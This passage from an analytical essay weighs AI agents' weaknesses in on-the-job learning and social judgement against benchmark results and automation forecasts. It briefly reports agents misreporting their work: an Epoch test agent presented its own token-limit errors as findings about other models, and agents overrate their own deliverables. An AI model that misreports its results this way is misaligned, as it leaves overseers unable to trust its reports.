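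The agents remained gullible. They were willing to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until someone pointed out that American law forbids trade in onion futures. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who had a similar agent in their newsroom, talked it into giving its stock away, and it lost more than \$1,000. A shopkeeper with better social judgement would have suspected the reporters, but ordinary software that blocks any sale below cost would also have stopped them. Simple limits on what an agent is permitted to do can prevent many failures of social judgement, as long as someone foresees the trick.

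### Colleagues made of software

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested AI agents in a simulated software firm with internal websites, a chat system and coworkers played by a language model. Agents attempted 175 tasks in programming, finance, personnel and administration. The best agent, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of them.

The benchmark also gives partial credit. If $f$ is the share of a task's points that an agent earns and $S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, the score is

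$$S_{\text{partial}} = 0.5f + 0.5\,S_{\text{full}}$$

Gemini averaged 39.3%, which means it earned about 48% of all points. On the tasks it failed, it earned about 26% of the points. Most failed tasks were therefore missing more than a polite message to the right person.

Agents did badly on tasks that required the chat system, and Xu and colleagues conclude that models still lack communication skills. In one case, an agent asked a colleague called Alex whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi, but the agent treated the task as finished and never wrote to her. The agent may just have lost track of its instructions, as it could have done with a list of files, even though this looks like a social failure.

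Other failures had little to do with people. Agents that read web pages as text couldn't close a welcome pop-up and got stuck, while an agent that looked at the screen had less trouble. One agent couldn't find the colleague it needed to ask, so it gave another user that colleague's name. Agents also did worse on finance and administration tasks than on programming tasks. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because developers have concentrated on programming, which has plenty of public training data.

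Isolating the effect of communication would require rerunning each task with the colleague's answer already in the instructions. A large improvement would suggest that the agent had failed in the conversation, while no improvement would suggest that it had failed in the spreadsheet work afterward. Juneja and colleagues ran a similar check on the tasks in their simulated house. TheAgentCompany has no such control and no human baseline.

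TheAgentCompany can't test learning over months either, because it creates or resets its environment for each task and has no history of past operations, as *WorkWorlds* (2026), a newer benchmark, points out. An agent therefore can't learn from earlier months' work that, say, the supplier list marked "old" is the right one.

### Freelance projects without clients or colleagues

The Remote Labor Index uses real commissions. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects from freelancers, including architectural drawings, animations, data analysis and games. A person had needed 28.9 hours on average. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best scores have risen fast:

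| Reported | Best agent | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

In the latest figures, from the ranking of 10 November, Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's Dutch news report *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026).

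Neither of the two gaps can explain much of the early failure rate. None of the projects involve talking to the client or working in a team, so an agent can't fail by misreading anyone in conversation. Mazeika and colleagues also checked that each brief and its files contained enough information, so an agent doesn't need months of experience with a firm. It may still have to learn within a project, for example how an unfamiliar file is organised. The evaluators' complaints about the first agents were more basic, such as a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. They found that 45.6% of deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files.

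Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, which runs the index with the Center for AI Safety, blamed poor reliability. 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026), a Chinese-language news report from June, reports her saying that agents misunderstood the brief, left parts out, and failed to combine the parts into a coherent whole. Small errors could add up to numbers like those in the table. If each project has 20 independent parts, an agent that gets each part right 83% of the time completes about 2.4% of projects, while one that gets each part right 96% of the time completes 44%.

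Sehwag didn't expect rapid improvement, but within five months the best score had risen about tenfold. The simple calculation implies that agents should fail more often on longer projects, if these have more parts, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents succeed no less often on projects that take people longer. The kind of work seems to matter more than the amount. Agents can finish in minutes some drawings that take people hours, but they can't play-test a fast computer game.

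The Center says current agents are weakest at using graphical software. For example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. Agents also overrate their own work, so the Center added a separate critic agent that inspects each deliverable and sends it back for revision. When the Center tried an automated judge in place of human evaluators, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%.

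Poor self-assessment shows how hard it is to sort failures into separate categories. It is enough to spoil a single project, and it is also one of the two weaknesses that Greenblatt thought held back learning. If an agent believes its bad drawing is good, it won't know to correct the mistakes next time.

It's also unclear what caused the scores to rise. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard describes a limit of \$30 per project. By July, the Center allowed most models \$50 and Fable 5 \$150, with up to 24 hours per project, more professional software and the critic. These changes may account for part of the jump from 4.17% to 15.8%. But agents went from 2.5% to 41.3% without any method for learning across projects in the weeks or months after release, so the lack of such learning can't have been what held them back on these projects in 2025.

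Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on the index and similar benchmarks wouldn't imply that AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained.

### Work inside a real organisation

Epoch AI tried agents on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements an employee would have to meet. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

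The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or learning a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, which resembles Patel's complaint that models don't absorb an employer's preferences. But the examples were in its context, so forgetting doesn't explain the failure. It may not have identified the style, or it may have identified it but lacked the skill to reproduce it.

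In another task, GPT-6 Astra planned and ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models. Patel says good employees examine their failures, and a careful researcher would have done so here, but she could have noticed the problem without first spending six months at Epoch.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, and none met the standard for employees. Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

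### When one obstacle hides another

A simple calculation shows how Patel and Greenblatt could both be right. Suppose the office manager gets through a month only if it avoids serious failures of learning, of social judgement and of everything else, and that these are independent:

$$P = p_{\text{learning}} \times p_{\text{social}} \times p_{\text{other}}$$

With invented values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the agent succeeds in 4% of months. Perfect learning would raise that to 8%, a change the employer would hardly notice. If better software use and fewer careless errors bring the last factor to 0.9, the agent succeeds in 36% of months, and perfect learning would raise that to 72%. Imperfect learning therefore lowers the success rate by 4 percentage points in the first case and 36 in the second. As agents improve at the kind of work in the Remote Labor Index, the two gaps should account for more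 of the remaining failures.

But real failures aren't independent, and a fair test would have to allow for that. An employer could test the same agent with every combination of two aids: its notes from earlier months, and a daily briefing from a colleague on what each person knows and how they are likely to react. None of the trials above did this. If only the notes helped, the obstacle would be learning, and if only the briefing helped, it would be social judgement. The agent might need both to deal with the printer, because without its notes it would forget his last reaction, and without the briefing it might have noted only that he replied late.

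## How do forecasts of general-purpose automation treat the two gaps?

No experiment has yet shown how much either gap holds an agent back in a whole job, so forecasters of general-purpose automation have to make assumptions about both. Few state them. The assumptions usually follow from the test results they extrapolate or from how they define the milestone they are predicting.

### METR's horizons compare newcomers with newcomers

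Many forecasts start from the work of METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR times professionals on each task, runs the model on it six times, and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. The curve has roughly this form:

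$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes people, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 16 hours and $k$ is 1, the model completes half of the 16-hour tasks, 80% of the 4-hour tasks and 98% of the 20-minute tasks. An employer who needs 98% reliability could therefore use the model only for tasks that take people about 20 minutes or less.

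METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and software can check the results. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's measurements page, compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the project. The measurements therefore leave out much of the learning gap, because the person and the model both start fresh. In an office, the person would be much faster by her sixth month. If familiarity makes her four times as fast, a task that counts as 8 hours on METR's scale takes her only 2.

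METR itself gives this as one reason an 8-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI can automate all jobs. It adds that most jobs involve dealing with other people and have results that no algorithm can score. An agent could therefore reach a very long horizon without closing either gap.

### How fast the horizons grow

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Later estimates are closer to four months. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

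Small differences in the doubling time add up over several years. Getting from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings. Counting from spring 2026, a model would reach 2,000 hours around the end of 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, in the second half of 2028 if it doubles every four months, and in 2030 if it doubles every seven months.

Two reanalyses tested how reliable these numbers are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about five months of progress at the four-month rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going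 from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth is thus weak evidence of how fast models will master longer work.

METR updated its tests in November, adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse where a task required judgement. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less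 well than people did. Although a program can't fully check performance on these two tasks, neither requires months of experience or a working relationship with anyone.

Figures from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents working on the company's own research completed 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours, and 35% of tasks that take four to eight. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that such data refute forecasts based on METR's horizons, and that the difference between test results and real work is growing. He is right that agents do worse at real work than their horizons suggest, since a model with a 16-hour horizon should find a three-hour task easy. But OpenAI's agents are improving quickly too, as in March they had completed only 23% of the shorter tasks and 13%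 of the longer ones. Agents may do worse at work because they lack context, misjudge colleagues or don't know about unwritten goals, and OpenAI's figures don't separate these causes.

### From a horizon to a date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people at nearly everything within a few years. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the group considered METR's measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, although critics call its tasks unrealistic. The group's model first predicts an "automated coder", a milestone reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

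*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) brought this milestone forward. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought METR's horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Both changes shorten the forecast. If the 80% horizon is 2 hours now and the requirement is a working year, reaching it takes ten doublings, or 55 months at the old rate and 40 at the new one. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes another 1.6 doublings, or about half a year. The group's own model is more complicated because it allows the doublings to speed up.

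This forecast accounts for the learning gap in the horizon it requires. A company that lays off all its engineers also loses the people who remember why its software works the way it does. An automated coder has to make up for that lost knowledge, but METR's tasks don't test whether it can. Requiring a horizon of a year instead of a day allows for such differences between the tasks and the job without measuring them, so the size of the allowance is a judgement.

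Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote in August that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other methods, one based on the revenue of AI companies and the other on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the engineers at those companies. The second method extrapolates $u - 1$, where $u$ is the uplift. To use invented numbers, $u - 1$ would have to double four times, from 0.5 to 8, for uplift to rise from 1.5 to 9.

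Uplift comes from real work, so an agent that forgets a project's history or misreads a colleague produces less of it. But the engineer working with the agent makes up for many of these weaknesses, because she remembers the history and knows which colleague to ask. Uplift could therefore keep rising smoothly until a company tried to use the agent without her.

The group's latest forecast is much earlier. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was a METR report on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. They published quickly and called part of the analysis highly preliminary.

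The group's record gives some reason to discount this. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised that figure to about 75%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

### Panels and forecasting sites

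Other forecasts rely on people's overall judgement. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree such AI exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for a group of "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. An expert who held both median views would give a 40% chance of arrival by 2050 ($0.8 \times 0.5$).

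In late July 2026, the community on Metaculus, a forecasting site where anyone can submit predictions, expected the first "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first "general AI system" in October 2032. The tests listed for weakly general AI include a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. Those for a general AI system include a two-hour conversation with judges who try to identify it as a machine, exam questions from many fields, programming problems and assembling a model car.

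| Forecast | What has to exist | Date | Learning on the job | Understanding people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Required | Required |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Required | Required |
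| Metaculus, weakly general | A system that passes the first list of tests | August 2028 | Within one game | In conversation |
| Metaculus, general | A system that passes the second list | October 2032 | Not over months | In conversation |

A system could pass every test on either Metaculus list and still forget the printer's owner by the next morning, so the forecast dates are weak evidence of when an AI office manager could work alone.

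The definitions in the first two rows both require AI to do the work of managers, negotiators and therapists, yet the forecast dates are more than two decades apart. The definitions differ too little to explain this. Most of the difference in dates must come from how hard the forecasters think the remaining problems are and how much they expect AI to help solve them. The panel also gave its answers months before METR reported on Anthropic.

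### Dated predictions about learning

A few people have put dates on the learning gap itself. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. His test was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. In December 2025, he wrote that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, which is consistent with his 2032 estimate. He expected companies to release limited versions first. By November 2026, Patel was one of the forecasters Mowshowitz discussed as having moved to shorter timelines, so he may no longer hold the 2032 estimate.

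In reply to the June essay, Kokotajlo gave even odds for the end of 2028. Andrej Karpathy's estimate is later. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the problems were solvable but difficult, and that "it just feels like a decade to me". He based this on about 15 years of watching how other people's predictions turned out. According to *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026), a reader's summary, the decade is the time AI will need to do everything a worker can do, including learning continually and using a computer.

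Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the boldest prediction. Transformer reports that he expected someone to solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Public results through the end of November didn't support this. The best agent in *Continual Learning Bench* achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement, and the methods that reduced forgetting had worked only in small models. Patel still treated the problem as unsolved in August. However, Douglas didn't say what would count as satisfying, and an AI company could have a better unpublished method.

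None of these people gave a date for theory of mind. Patel came closest with another prediction from 2025, when he gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do his firm's taxes from start to finish, including emailing back and forth with anyone who still owes an invoice. Ordinary politeness would be enough with most people, so success wouldn't show that an agent could handle someone who takes offence at reminders.

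### Two scorecards that include both abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. It divides this into ten abilities worth 10 points each. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, the ability closest to continual learning. Theory of mind is worth only 2 points, as part of reasoning.

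A total like this can hide a serious weakness. A system with no long-term learning could reach 90, and one with no theory of mind could reach 98, but an employer might be unable to use either without supervision. The scores are also more than a year old, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025, rate AI on nine scales from 1 to 5, where 5 is full human ability. AI got a 3 for knowledge, learning and memory and a 2 for social interaction. The knowledge, learning and memory scale combines stored knowledge with the ability to learn, and language models are released with far more knowledge than they can gain afterwards. That may be why the OECD's rating looks so much better than the zero from Hendrycks and colleagues. The OECD rated systems from late 2024, so its ratings don't cover progress made in 2026.

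### How much the gaps change the odds

Suppose the chance of solving learning on the job by 2030 is 0.6, the chance of solving social judgement is 0.8, and the chance of solving everything else is 0.7. These numbers are invented. If general-purpose automation requires all three, and success in one says nothing about the others, the chance is

$$0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \approx 0.34$$

If the three are so closely linked that whoever solves the hardest has also solved the other two, the chance is 0.6. If neither gap matters because notes and fixed procedures are good enough, the chance is 0.7.

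The forecast here depends more on whether the two problems are linked than on whether the gaps matter. Treating the problems as fully linked instead of independent adds 26 percentage points, and then dropping both gaps adds only 10 more. Two forecasters who agree on how hard each problem is can therefore still give very different dates.

Progress on the three problems is probably linked, because more computing power and better training methods would help with all of them. But the chance could fall below 0.34 if progress on one came at the expense of another, for instance because companies moved their researchers to the most profitable problem. The lowest chance consistent with these numbers is 0.1.

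### Could automated research close the gaps sooner?

The strongest possible link is AI that does AI research. Kokotajlo's argument for 2028 depends on it. He expects research to accelerate once AI can write software better than people, and again once it can do all the research. A method for flexible learning that might otherwise come in 2032 would then arrive within months. In the example above, success at everything else might raise the chance of solving learning to 0.8, and success at both might raise the chance of solving social judgement to 0.95. The combined probability would be $0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.95$, or about 0.53 instead of 0.34.

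METR's report on Anthropic is the best evidence that the acceleration has begun. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation, after which METR concluded that Anthropic had made as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in about two. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with large uncertainty. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, the figure Lifland and colleagues used.

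But METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and in the public version Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Staff mostly used AI as an assistant. In informal polls they rated themselves up to 12 times as productive with it, while the company's progress only doubled. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, but if they are even roughly right, something other than how fast staff work is limiting the research.

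The measure of progress also consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it could double without any improvement in learning on the job. Automated researchers should do best on problems with quick, reliable tests, such as forgetting, where a program can train a model overnight and check its old abilities in the morning. Testing whether a model gets better at a job over six months would take six months, even with a thousand copies of the experiment running at once, unless a simulated office were realistic enough to replace the real one. Research on theory of mind has a similar problem, since a simulated person would react only as the simulation's designers, or another model, predicted. Someone also has to invent the right tests, and METR's staff judged every test that AI designed for them to be useless.

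Patel thinks the plan is implausible. People have looked for a general learning algorithm for most of a century, and he doubts that a system without a child's ability to learn will find it. He also takes the companies' spending on practice environments for office skills as a sign that they don't expect automated researchers soon. Neither argument is decisive. Researchers have often built systems that can do what they can't, such as beating the world champion at Go, and a company may want the income from office skills in the meantime. Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, expects full automation of AI research before any AI matches the best human learners at learning from few examples.

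### When copies pool what they learn

Patel expects that once AI can learn on the job, it will have large effects even without further research. If 10,000 copies of a model each spent a year in a different office and combined what they learned, one model would gain 10,000 years of experience in one year. It would in effect be learning every job at once, and Patel thinks it could quickly become superintelligent.

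Greenblatt calls this reasonable but sees a limit. He estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about $3\times10^{23}$ operations, while training runs were about to reach $10^{27}$, some 3,300 times more. A system that learned as well as the best people, using the same computation per experience, would therefore far surpass them almost immediately. He concludes that the first systems to learn well will probably be less efficient than people or use much more computation, and that either would slow progress.

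In December 2025, Patel himself raised the objection that returns would diminish, since the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their clients and the next thousand less. He suggested that the gains might follow a power law. If mistakes fell in proportion to $n^{-0.1}$, for example, going from one copy to 1,000 would halve them, and halving them again would take a million copies. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay replied that many jobs have a long tail of rare situations, which an AI has to handle before it can replace a person instead of helping one. If so, later copies would still add something important, but the last steps towards automating whole jobs would be slow.

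By August 2026, Patel was putting more weight on the advantage of being ahead. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he predicted that the best model would attract the most users, learn the most from them and so extend its lead. This is hard to reconcile with a steep fall in returns, which would let a competitor catch up with far fewer users. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly returns fall, which nobody has measured for an AI that learns on the job.

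Pooling also has practical limits. Patel concedes that merging many separately trained versions of a model may be harder than updating one version for one customer. He also estimates that the hardware works efficiently only when it serves more than 2,400 requests at once with the same weights, and that a single user with a private version might pay over 100 times as much per request. A large company could make enough requests to run its own version efficiently, but a firm of forty people probably couldn't, unless the changes fitted into a small adapter.

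Much of what the office manager learns wouldn't help other firms anyway. Its experience with the printing firm's owner might teach the shared model that some suppliers resent written reminders. The next office manager would then start with better guesses, but it would still have to find out which of its own suppliers resent them.
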